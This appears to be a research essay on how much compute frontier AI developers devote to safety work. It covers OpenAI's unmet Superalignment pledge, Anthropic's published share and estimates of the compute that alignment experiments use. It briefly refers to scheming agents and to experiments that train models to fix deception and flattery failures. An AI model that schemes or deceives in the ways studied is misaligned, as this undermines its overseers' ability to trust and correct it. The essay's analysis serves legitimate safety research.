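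Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over a "multi-year period". He said OpenAI had always intended this for safety efforts across the company rather than for one team, and that it was continuing to uphold the commitment. He did not say how much compute this was or give a schedule. NDTV (2024) summarised his reply as a promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, again omitting that the percentage applied to what the company had secured by 2023.

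Altman gave yet another version the next day, posting that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company". Taken literally, this means a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power for as long as the commitment lasts. But he introduced it with "as we said last july", so he was more likely restating the original pledge loosely than promising many times as much.

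Kwon had a point about the team, since the 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute. Superalignment's low share therefore does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its word. But Kwon also changed the purpose of the compute from aligning superintelligence to AI safety, which the 2023 wording does not support. AI safety is a broader category that, across a company, can include misuse classifiers, monitoring and routine tests of new products.

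The broader purpose makes the pledge much easier to meet. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative breakdown of a company's compute, misuse classifiers use 4 percent. If OpenAI's classifiers used that share and its capacity tripled yearly from July 2023, they would have used more than 20 percent of its July 2023 capacity by about the end of 2024. OpenAI could then have counted the pledge as fulfilled even if it did no alignment research.

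### The report of 1 to 2 percent

In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Four people who had worked on the safety team or closely with it told the reporters that it had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

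Farrow and Marantz also reported that team members believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. From the passage's wording, OpenAI seems to be denying the claim about hardware, not the 1 to 2 percent. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she did, that supports the source who told Kahn that the shortage began before the fight over Altman. Leike told the reporters that the announcement had been "a pretty effective retention tool". They estimated that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

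Tech Brew, summarising the investigation, wrote that the team got about 1 to 2 percent "on the oldest hardware". The investigation described only "most" of the team's compute that way, and Tech Brew left out OpenAI's denial about the hardware.

How far 1 to 2 percent falls short depends on what it is a percentage of. The figure most naturally refers to OpenAI's compute at the time, which was growing. If capacity tripled yearly, it averaged about 1.7 times C, the July 2023 amount, over the team's ten months, so the team had roughly 1.7 to 3.3 percent of C. If the four people meant a share of the July 2023 amount, the team had 1 to 2 percent of C. Either way, it received less than the 5 percent of C due under the smaller of the two even schedules. Only the schedule with most of the compute in year four fits, and Kahn's source had suggested the same 1 or 2 percent for that schedule's early years.

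Old chips could make the shortfall larger. If the 1 to 2 percent is a share of GPU-hours and the team's chips did, say, a third as much work per hour as OpenAI's average chip, the team would have had only about 0.3 to 0.7 percent of the company's computing power. If the percentage already allows for differences between chips, no correction is needed, but the quoted passage does not specify whether it does.

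Former OpenAI staff testified about safety at the company in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, though apparently not about the 20 percent. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had abandoned the organisation's charitable mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. She agreed under cross-examination that commercial AI needed large amounts of computing power but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Mendocino Voice (2026) did not mention the compute pledge in its report of her testimony.

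The newspaper's account dates the disbanding of Superalignment to the end of 2024, when OpenAI also dissolved Campbell's team. Kahn reported it within days, in May 2024, so his date is more likely to be right. The jury settled Musk's claims in Altman's favor, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but the verdict has no bearing on how many GPU-hours the safety team received.

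### What the anonymous accounts establish

Kahn had about six sources, and Farrow and Marantz had four. Some may be the same people, since the team had only about 25 members when it ended. The two reports together therefore rest on about six to ten people, and probably on fewer than ten independent sources.

The people who talked to reporters may have been more dissatisfied than colleagues who did not. They also took a risk, since some feared for their jobs and others feared losing their vested shares because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time strictly banned criticising the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the paperwork.

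The claim that the team's requests for compute were refused is more certain than the percentage. Anyone on the team would have known what it asked for and whether it got it. Calculating its share also required knowing the company's total compute, which fewer employees are likely to have known. Leike confirmed publicly that compute was short. Kwon's letter does not contradict any of this, because he argued that the pledge was never for one team and did not claim that the team had received the compute.

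There is little doubt that Superalignment received far less than a fifth of C. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the sources described one team over ten months, while the pledge covers every team's work on aligning superintelligence over four years. The sources gave no figure for what other teams used, and in May 2024 they could not have known what OpenAI would do by 2027.

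For an estimate of neglectedness, the amount of compute the team received matters more than whether OpenAI kept its word. If the New Yorker figure is right, an analyst who credited Superalignment with a fifth of OpenAI's compute in 2023 would have overstated the team's compute by a factor of ten to twenty. Under the k/R formula, the analyst would have underestimated the value of the next GPU-hour for that kind of research by up to the same factor, depending on the team's share of R.

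### What would settle the matter by July 2027

To check the pledge, an auditor would need to know how much compute OpenAI counted as secured in July 2023 and how many GPU-hours, converted to a standard chip, its teams have since used on aligning superintelligence. Detailed job logs of the kind Dean and Larsen propose would show the GPU-hours for any period when OpenAI kept them. For 2023 and 2024, the best evidence might be the quarterly compute budgets and the flex requests, including those managers refused. The schedule would matter less in an audit after July 2027, because all the compute is due by then on every fixed reading of the pledge.

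The auditor would also have to decide whether compute used to build a general AI researcher counts towards the pledge. If it did, OpenAI could meet the target by counting compute for a system it would have built anyway to speed up capabilities research.

The amounts are now small for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the company had computing power equivalent to about 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024, which implies roughly 96,000 a year earlier if capacity grew fourfold in 2024. If C was about that size, 0.8 C-years is some 670 million H100-hours and 0.2 C-years is about 170 million. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, an estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents, could supply the larger amount in 16 days and the smaller in four. These figures are rough, and the amounts would be several times higher if "secured" included chips on order, but OpenAI could still deliver any of the fixed amounts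 in the final months.

Researchers would struggle to use so much compute well all at once. Alignment experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones, so a few weeks of abundant chips cannot replace three years of steady access. Many of the people who would have used the compute have also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August 2024. Some former members of Superalignment were doing similar work on other teams, where their GPU-hours would count towards the pledge as OpenAI wrote it in 2023.

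## What developers disclose about their safety compute now

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that about 6 percent of its research and development compute went to safety during one week in July. OpenAI did not provide an estimate of its current share with its 2023 pledge. No other large developer appears to have published a comparable figure. For those companies, outsiders have only estimates of total compute and indirect signs such as research papers and staff numbers.

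### Anthropic's estimate for one week in July

Anthropic released the estimate on 17 September, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and so could help enforce a slowdown (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

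According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 and AI-driven research about 12 percent. An alignment experiment run by an AI agent could count as both, so the combined share was between about 12 percent, if AI drove all the safety work, and 18 percent, if it drove none.

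Anthropic sorted its compute using best-effort labels, and labelling errors matter a great deal for such a small category. If the labels wrongly put 2 percent of all other research under safety, the true safety share would be about 4.1 percent, almost a third lower than the published figure. Missing 2 percent of the safety jobs would matter much less, since the true share would be 6.1 percent.

"Safety work" is also broader than safety research and could include routine tests of a new model before release. If such tests made up a quarter of Anthropic's safety work, safety research would have had 4.5 percent of research compute. A definition that counts unclear cases as capabilities work, as Westover and Sheffield's does, would instead make the published share too low.

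A single week may also be unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about a tenth of its 2024 research compute budget on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A company is unlikely to spread its final runs evenly over the year. If it did them all in three months, they would take 40 percent of research compute in those months. A safety team that got a constant share of the remaining compute, and averaged 6 percent of all research compute over the year, would have 4 percent during the runs and 6.7 percent the rest of the time. Heavy testing before a release could instead raise the safety team's share.

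Anthropic wants to track its compute partly to see how a developer's priorities change, which will require repeated estimates using the same labels. It expects its figures to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down. It also plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations monitor such measurements from inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The July estimate predates any such arrangement, so it is based on Anthropic's own records and judgement.

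EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also discussed reserving compute for safety work and limiting how much AI research agents can use. To reserve 6 percent for safety, a company would first have to define which compute counts toward the total.

### How the denominator changes the share

Anthropic divided its safety compute by its research compute, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative company, capabilities research gets 64 percent of all compute and other research 4 percent, while 7 percent is idle. If all the other research concerns safety, the company could truthfully publish any of these figures:

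| Safety research as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research compute | 4 / 64 | 6.3% |
| All research compute | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| All compute except idle machines | 4 / 93 | 4.3% |
| All compute | 4 / 100 | 4.0% |

Either of the first two rows makes a company look more committed to safety than the last row, which a critic would choose. The gap between the first two figures and the last widens as a company uses more of its chips to serve customers. If Anthropic used 80 percent of its compute for research in July, safety work had 4.8 percent of the total, compared with 2.4 percent if it used 40 percent for research.

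The share can also change while safety researchers have the same number of chips. Dean and Larsen's second example is a company that has agreed to slow down. Its capabilities research, including customer use that feeds training, falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, and serving customers rises to 51 percent. If safety research stayed at 4 percent of all compute, its share of research compute would nearly triple, from 5.7 to 16.7 percent.

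Rapid progress could instead reduce the share of research compute that goes to safety. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, their company has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion, because the researchers have more ideas to test. If the extra chips all went to capabilities teams, the safety share would fall even though the safety team had as much compute as before.

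R in the k/R formula is an amount of resources, so a safety percentage is of little use without the company's total compute. The percentage also depends on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or operations. Denain and Wu note that experiments usually get less computation out of each chip than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If safety jobs ran their chips at 10 percent of the theoretical maximum and all other research ran at 20 percent, a safety team with 6 percent of the GPU-hours would perform only about 3.1 percent of the operations. GPU-hours are the better measure of what the company gave up, while operations better indicate how large an experiment the team could run.

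### Total compute at five developers

The best public totals are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025, but does not estimate safety compute. It converts different chips to Nvidia H100s according to how many operations each can theoretically perform.

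| Developer | Compute in H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent range | Published share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | No current share known |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | None known |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | About 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | None known |
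| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | None known |

Together, the five companies had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. The only published safety share is for Anthropic, which had about a fifth of that compute and may not be typical. If the other four used half their compute for research, each percentage point of that research compute used for safety would be about 25,000 H100 equivalents.

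#### Anthropic

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total computing power relies heavily on a figure from OpenAI, a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI allowed for bias in that figure and multiplied it by an estimated 865 H100 equivalents per megawatt. Reported spending suggests a smaller fleet, because Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill of $6.8 billion was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's, but cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference. Epoch AI's estimates for Amazon data centres built for Anthropic support a total of over a million H100 equivalents.

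Most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. If research had 60 percent of the chips and safety work had 6 percent of research's chips, safety work would have had about 43,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or between 30,000 and 62,000 across Epoch AI's range for the fleet. The 6 percent share is from July 2026, seven months after the fleet estimate, so the result is probably too low for July. Even so, 43,000 is about twice 20 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, which would be about 21,000 of the 103,000 H100 equivalents Epoch AI estimates it had. Anthropic's 6 percent may well be more compute than OpenAI's 20 percent, on the narrower readings of what OpenAI had "secured".

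#### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over several years, which it gave in terms of electrical power. Reported figures suggest that it split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. That implies roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents for research at the end of 2025. Each percentage point of this research compute devoted to safety would be about 9,000 H100 equivalents.

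OpenAI does not appear to have published the percentage of its computing power that currently goes to safety research. Its 2023 pledge, 2024 letter to senators and 2026 estimate of monitoring costs do not give it, and the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent was for a team that OpenAI disbanded in 2024.

Epoch AI's compute totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in whether they include models run on cloud partners' services. Anthropic pays for this compute, and Epoch AI includes it in the company's total. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models, so Epoch AI leaves it out. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25 percent, and an increase of that size would lower a safety share of 4 percent to 3.2 percent.

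#### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Even Google DeepMind's total computing power is hard to establish. Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100 equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025 and estimates that about 69 percent of them were in operation. It guesses that DeepMind's work, including running its Gemini models for customers, took 35 percent of the half that serves Google's cloud business and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall. Multiplying 5 million by 69 percent and then by 46 percent gives about 1.58 million H100 equivalents for DeepMind.

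Epoch AI found weak evidence that about a million of those were for research. The evidence comes partly from a line in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that consists mostly of shared AI research costs. That line came to almost $17 billion in 2025, but it also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and it does not separate safety research from other research. Epoch AI is also unsure how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's ordinary products, such as advertising, so it is unclear what total should be used to calculate a safety share for DeepMind.

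Meta does not disclose hard numbers on how it divides its compute, according to Epoch AI, so outsiders have to estimate how much its frontier AI lab gets before they can estimate how much goes to safety. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the lab gets about half, with a range from a third to four-fifths. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes its recommendation systems. But that spending also covered things other than AI, so outsiders can't tell from it how many chips the lab received.

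SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had the smallest fleet of the five. It has since begun renting some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. A safety share calculated from all the chips SpaceXAI owns would therefore include chips its own researchers cannot use.

#### What stock-market filings can add

Denain and Wu write that companies rarely say how they allocate compute, and that their best source so far has been the documents companies publish before selling shares to the public. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai reported in such documents that they had spent $141 million and $216 million, respectively, on research compute over recent 12-month periods. Denain and Wu hoped that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide similar figures when they listed their shares.

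A research total from a filing would provide the denominator Anthropic used, but not the numerator, because a company has to sort its research by purpose to know how much of it is safety research. Lifland's proposed disclosures would provide both, since they would list safety research separately from other AI research and from serving customers.

### Publication counts as a substitute

Research papers are easier to count than GPU-hours. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. It used a Gemini model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show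 how the share of safety publications had changed.

Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, which the author called the biggest surprise in the data. OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly, although much of DeepMind's output concerned applications and experimental capabilities. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that people judging the companies only by their current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

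That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. A blog contains whatever a company wants to announce, and the author acknowledged that Anthropic's safety research might have kept a constant share while its product teams, such as the one behind Claude Code, posted more. OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. DeepMind's index lists papers, and listing a paper there is quite different from putting a post on a company's front page. The author thought DeepMind's share was the closest of the three to the true share of researchers' time.

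The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post changes a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. Titles reveal little about work that serves two purposes. A paper on human feedback counted entirely as safety research if the Gemini model gave it a 55 percent chance of being about safety, but not at all if the model gave it 45 percent.

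Even a perfect count of publications would not measure compute, because it gives every publication the same weight however many GPU-hours it took. If a company published ten safety papers that each used 10,000 GPU-hours and ten capabilities papers that each used 200,000, safety would account for half of its papers but less than 5 percent of the compute behind them. The company may also have used millions of GPU-hours on capabilities experiments that it keeps secret from competitors. Developers have less commercial reason to hide safety findings, so publication counts probably overstate safety's share of compute.

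Secrecy can affect safety research too. The author had heard from safety researchers at DeepMind that it was becoming harder to get resources or permission to publish. A fall in safety papers could therefore mean that safety researchers have fewer chips, or that they are doing the same research under stricter publication rules. The publication trends are a reasonable guide to what each company chooses to show the public, but they aren't enough to calculate R.

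### Safety staff shares as a substitute

The share of a company's researchers who work on safety does not reliably show how much of its compute goes to safety, because companies have no reason to give every researcher the same amount. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2025 that he would give the company's AI lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", which suggests that the ratio varies between companies. Compute needs also vary within a company. Someone writing safety policy may need almost no chips, while a colleague training misaligned models to test detection methods may need thousands.

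Headcount would not have revealed that OpenAI's managers were refusing the Superalignment team's requests for compute.

Tadepalli treats research labour and compute as separate inputs, each limiting how useful the other is. He uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If safety research followed the same formula, a team with a tenth as much compute as another of the same size would make about 35 percent as much progress.

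Labour in this model can come from people or from AI. AI-driven research took 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in July, but no headcount includes the agents that did it. As companies use more agents, a safety team could double its output without hiring anyone, or fall behind a capabilities team of the same size that had more chips for agents.

An analyst could still try to guess OpenAI's safety compute from the size of its safety staff. Anthropic has an estimated 43,000 H100 equivalents for safety work, or about 1,100 for each of its 40 technical safety workers in the 2025 field count. At the same rate, OpenAI's 15 would have about 16,000, just under 2 percent of its research compute. But if the count missed half of Anthropic's safety staff and none of OpenAI's, the estimate for OpenAI would fall to 8,000. If OpenAI gave each safety researcher three times as much compute as Anthropic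 did, the estimate would instead rise to 48,000.

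## Why compute access matters more in AI than in biosecurity or nuclear security

Every field relies on things that a count of grants and staff leaves out, such as laboratories, equipment and data. Biosecurity tries to prevent and contain dangerous outbreaks of disease, and nuclear security tries to keep nuclear weapons and materials from being stolen or used. Leaving out compute distorts the picture of AI safety more than it distorts either of these if four premises hold:

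1. AI safety researchers study large models, which cannot run without chips.
2. Their important experiments need many chips.
3. A few companies hold both the chips and the models.
4. Biosecurity and nuclear security do not depend to the same degree on their own industry's scarcest input.

All four claims are at least partly true. The claim that important experiments need many chips is the weakest, because researchers have done useful safety work on a single chip.

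### The object of study is a large model

A model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, usually take up two bytes each. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes of memory to store them and fits on one Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 H100s, just to store its parameters. Training takes several times as much memory, because the chips also have to store how each parameter should change.

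Alignment research did not always need this much hardware. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) observed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that most earlier work on aligning superhuman models had either kept to theory and toy problems or studied people supervising the models of the time. Theory still needs few chips, as does research on law, standards and company policy. The premise that compute access matters more in AI therefore applies only to experimental work. Just over half of the field's staff do technical research, and some of them are presumably theorists.

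Experimenters can often use a small model in place of a large one, but some behaviour appears only in large models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives this as a reason for building interpretability tools for models of up to 27 billion parameters. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that some families of alignment methods mostly failed on small models because the models were not capable enough. They thought the same methods might work on larger models.

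Some safety questions are about one particular model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a research programme in which each generation of AI agents helps align the next. The programme's final product is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (secretly working towards its own goals). Evidence from other models can inform that estimate, but eventually researchers have to test the new agent itself.

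### How much compute safety experiments have used

Managers often refused requests for more compute from OpenAI's Superalignment team. In the team's best-known experiment, Burns and colleagues (2023) studied whether people could supervise an AI system smarter than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labelled a set of examples, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers trained a stronger model on those labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as good as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the difference in performance between the two. When the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80 percent.

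Burns and colleagues used a series of models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had originally taken about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. They did not report the total compute used for the experiment. They pointed out that the method works with any pair of weak and strong models and does not require expensive state-of-the-art ones. An outside team could have tested the idea cheaply on other models, but not on GPT-4.

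*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, gives more detail about the computing power used in interpretability research. The team released more than 400 sparse autoencoders (networks that sort a model's internal activity into patterns) for Gemma 2, a family of Google models that anyone can download. They trained the autoencoders on every layer of the two smaller models and selected layers of the largest, using 4 to 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each autoencoder.

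Gemma Scope took more than 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope needed at least 6 × 10²². An H100 running at 40 percent of its theoretical maximum performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, which makes the project equivalent to roughly 44,000 H100-hours. A thousand H100s could do that in under two days, but a university group with eight would need seven and a half months.

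Storage was another obstacle. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of recorded activity to disk because it calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it with the models. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the high cost of training a comprehensive set of these tools was limiting research outside industry.

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, was larger. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much, and training more than a trillion parameters in total. Google DeepMind did not say how much compute it used. A project's size is also a poor guide to its importance, since *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the same team had made fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

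In 2026, Wen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used AI agents to do alignment research for much less money. They returned to the weak-to-strong problem with two small open models, of half a billion and 4 billion parameters, partly to keep each training run under two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23 percent of the gap between the models. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and closed 97 percent. The 800 agent-hours cost about $18,000, including compute and the use of Claude.

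Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and the leaking of private information. An agent would propose a training method, train a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200, see the score and try again. The best method for each problem was the best of roughly 150. Trying 150 methods takes 75 chip-hours of training, or 750 for all ten problems, not counting scoring or the compute that ran the agents. The 43,000 H100 equivalents that Anthropic's safety work may have had at the end of 2025 could do that much training in about a minute.

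The winning methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven problems they made proposals for. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Other useful work needs even less compute. *SplInterp* (2025) compared two ways of training a sparse autoencoder on up to 10,000 recorded activations from the smallest Gemma 2 language model, and runs took 3 to 7 minutes. Researchers can also reuse tools that others have built. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested released tools from several developers, including both Gemma Scope collections, on at most 150,000 activations each. Training each Gemma Scope autoencoder had taken at least 4 billion tokens.

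| Experiment | Models studied | Compute or cost | Could outsiders download the models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 family | Total not published | No |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute | Yes |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | Not published; 110 petabytes stored | Yes |
| *SplInterp*, 2025 | Gemma 2, about 2 billion parameters | 3 to 7 minutes | Yes |
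| Wen and colleagues, main test | Qwen models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters | About $18,000 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, main test | Open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters | About 750 H200-hours of training | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, Claude test | Unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Not published | No |

The compute figures in the table all come from experiments on open models. The table has none for the two experiments on a developer's private models, which are the most likely to have needed many chips. A team with eight chips also does not usually propose an experiment that needs eight thousand, so a lack of large experiments outside the companies could mean either that nobody needs them or that nobody can pay for them.

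Some questions would take many chips to answer. For example, to learn whether filtering dangerous material out of the training text makes a model safer, researchers have to train models from scratch with and without the filter. Ten such runs at the scale of GPT-3 would take about 2.2 million H100-hours. A single run of 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times as many as GPT-3's training used, would take about 7 million H100-hours.

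### Cheap ideas and expensive confirmation

Capabilities research also includes both work that needs little compute and work that needs a lot. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 ideas that developers used in the initial training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each idea, it estimates from the original paper how many operations the experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

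The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. An H100 could do the same work in a little over a day. A quarter of the ideas needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but testing them could still require many chips at once. ZeRO, for example, which spreads a model's training over many chips, needed hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s.

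Barnett then asked how many of the ideas researchers could have developed under strict limits on compute. About half would still have been possible if no project could use more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically.

If ideas that raise capabilities often take this little compute to develop, good safety ideas may too, and a university with eight chips could work on both. But Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers on ideas that succeeded, and failed attempts could have used far more compute. The study also leaves out any discoveries that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept secret, and it covers only initial training, while much alignment research concerns the later stages.

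Costs are also rising. Among ideas that needed significant computation, the number of operations used to develop one grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computing per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. The cost of developing such an idea therefore roughly doubled each year. If operations kept growing at that rate until 2028, a typical idea of this kind would take 10²⁴ operations, or about a month on 1,000 H100s.

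Barnett also notes that testing whether an idea still works at a large scale may take much more compute than discovering it, and that his estimates often leave this out. For safety research, testing at scale is at least as important as discovery, since a method that makes only small models honest offers little protection.

Wen and colleagues tried such a check. One of their agents' best methods, discovered on the 4-billion-parameter model, had closed 78 percent of the gap between the small models. When they applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, and they did not try the more elaborate ways of doing so.

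Chen and colleagues had more success, with methods that still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had used. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions, and the best raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. These scores cover only the ten problems in the study, and the test did not show whether the improvement would last through further training.

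The bottleneck in this research is shifting from people to chips. Wen and colleagues wrote that they had more promising directions than human researchers to pursue them. If so, an extra chip would do less good than an extra researcher. But their own agents weaken this argument. Chen and colleagues put the hourly cost of running an agent at about $4, not counting the training experiments, compared with $150 for their human researchers. When research labour is that cheap, the experiments become a larger share of the cost. According to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), AI agents can already propose far more experiments than they can run, and a single experiment can take from hours to decades of GPU time.

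Harder safety problems would increase demand for compute. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. These experiments cannot finish in half an hour on one chip. Chen and colleagues think alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

### Chips are for sale, but frontier models' weights are not

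A model's weights are the parameters needed to run it independently. Chips and weights are both concentrated in a few companies, but for different reasons. Anyone with enough money can rent chips from a cloud provider, while ordinary customers cannot buy a copy of the weights of Claude or GPT.

Sastry and colleagues describe computing hardware as excludable, meaning that its owner can physically keep others from using it. A few companies dominate several steps in making AI chips, including design, fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the circuits. The five frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks together have millions of H100 equivalents. This concentration raises the price of chips for everyone else, but a donor can still get a particular research group the computing power it needs by paying for it.

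Anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, but frontier developers keep their best weights secret, and so far outsiders have mostly had to work with what the companies choose to offer. Access comes in several degrees:

- With ordinary paid access, a researcher can send the model text and read its answers. This is enough for many tests of behaviour, and the company supplies the chips.
- Some companies also let customers train a model further on their own examples, without seeing the weights.
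- With downloadable weights, a researcher can record and alter the model's internal activity, remove its safeguards and retrain it in any way. This requires the researcher's own chips.
- Employees may also have unfinished versions of a model, its training data, and the training system itself.

Extra chips help most with downloadable models, because they can't turn ordinary paid access into access to a model's internals. Several of the experiments above depended on access that only employees had. Burns and colleagues used GPT-4 before its alignment training and a private dataset from ChatGPT. Only Anthropic, or someone it had given access, could have tried Wen and colleagues' method on its production systems or given Chen and colleagues the unfinished Claude Opus 4.8.

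OpenAI tried to involve outsiders in weak-to-strong research by publishing its code and starting a $10 million grants programme for work on aligning superhuman AI, both announced in *weak to strong generalization*. A recipient could use the money to rent chips and repeat the experiment on open models, but the grant did not include GPT-4's weights.

How much this matters depends on how closely open models resemble private ones. Where they are similar, outsiders can discover a problem in an open model and tell the companies what to look for. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope partly because earlier work on proprietary models was difficult for other researchers to build on. But an outsider who finds that a method works on an open model still has to ask a frontier developer to test it on the newest private one.

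The developers have some good reasons to keep weights private. A thief or hostile user who obtained them could remove the model's safeguards. A company could instead let selected researchers examine the weights in its offices, on its own chips. That would reduce the security risk, but the company would decide who could come and what they could study. It would also have to take the compute from another team.

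### Compute for outside researchers

Nvidia made the largest recent offer of chips to outsiders. In October 2026 it pledged computing worth $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, for AI safety and security research in the United Kingdom. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers will get computing capacity instead of grants, and British cloud companies will supply it. Nvidia had not yet settled which companies would take part or on what terms.

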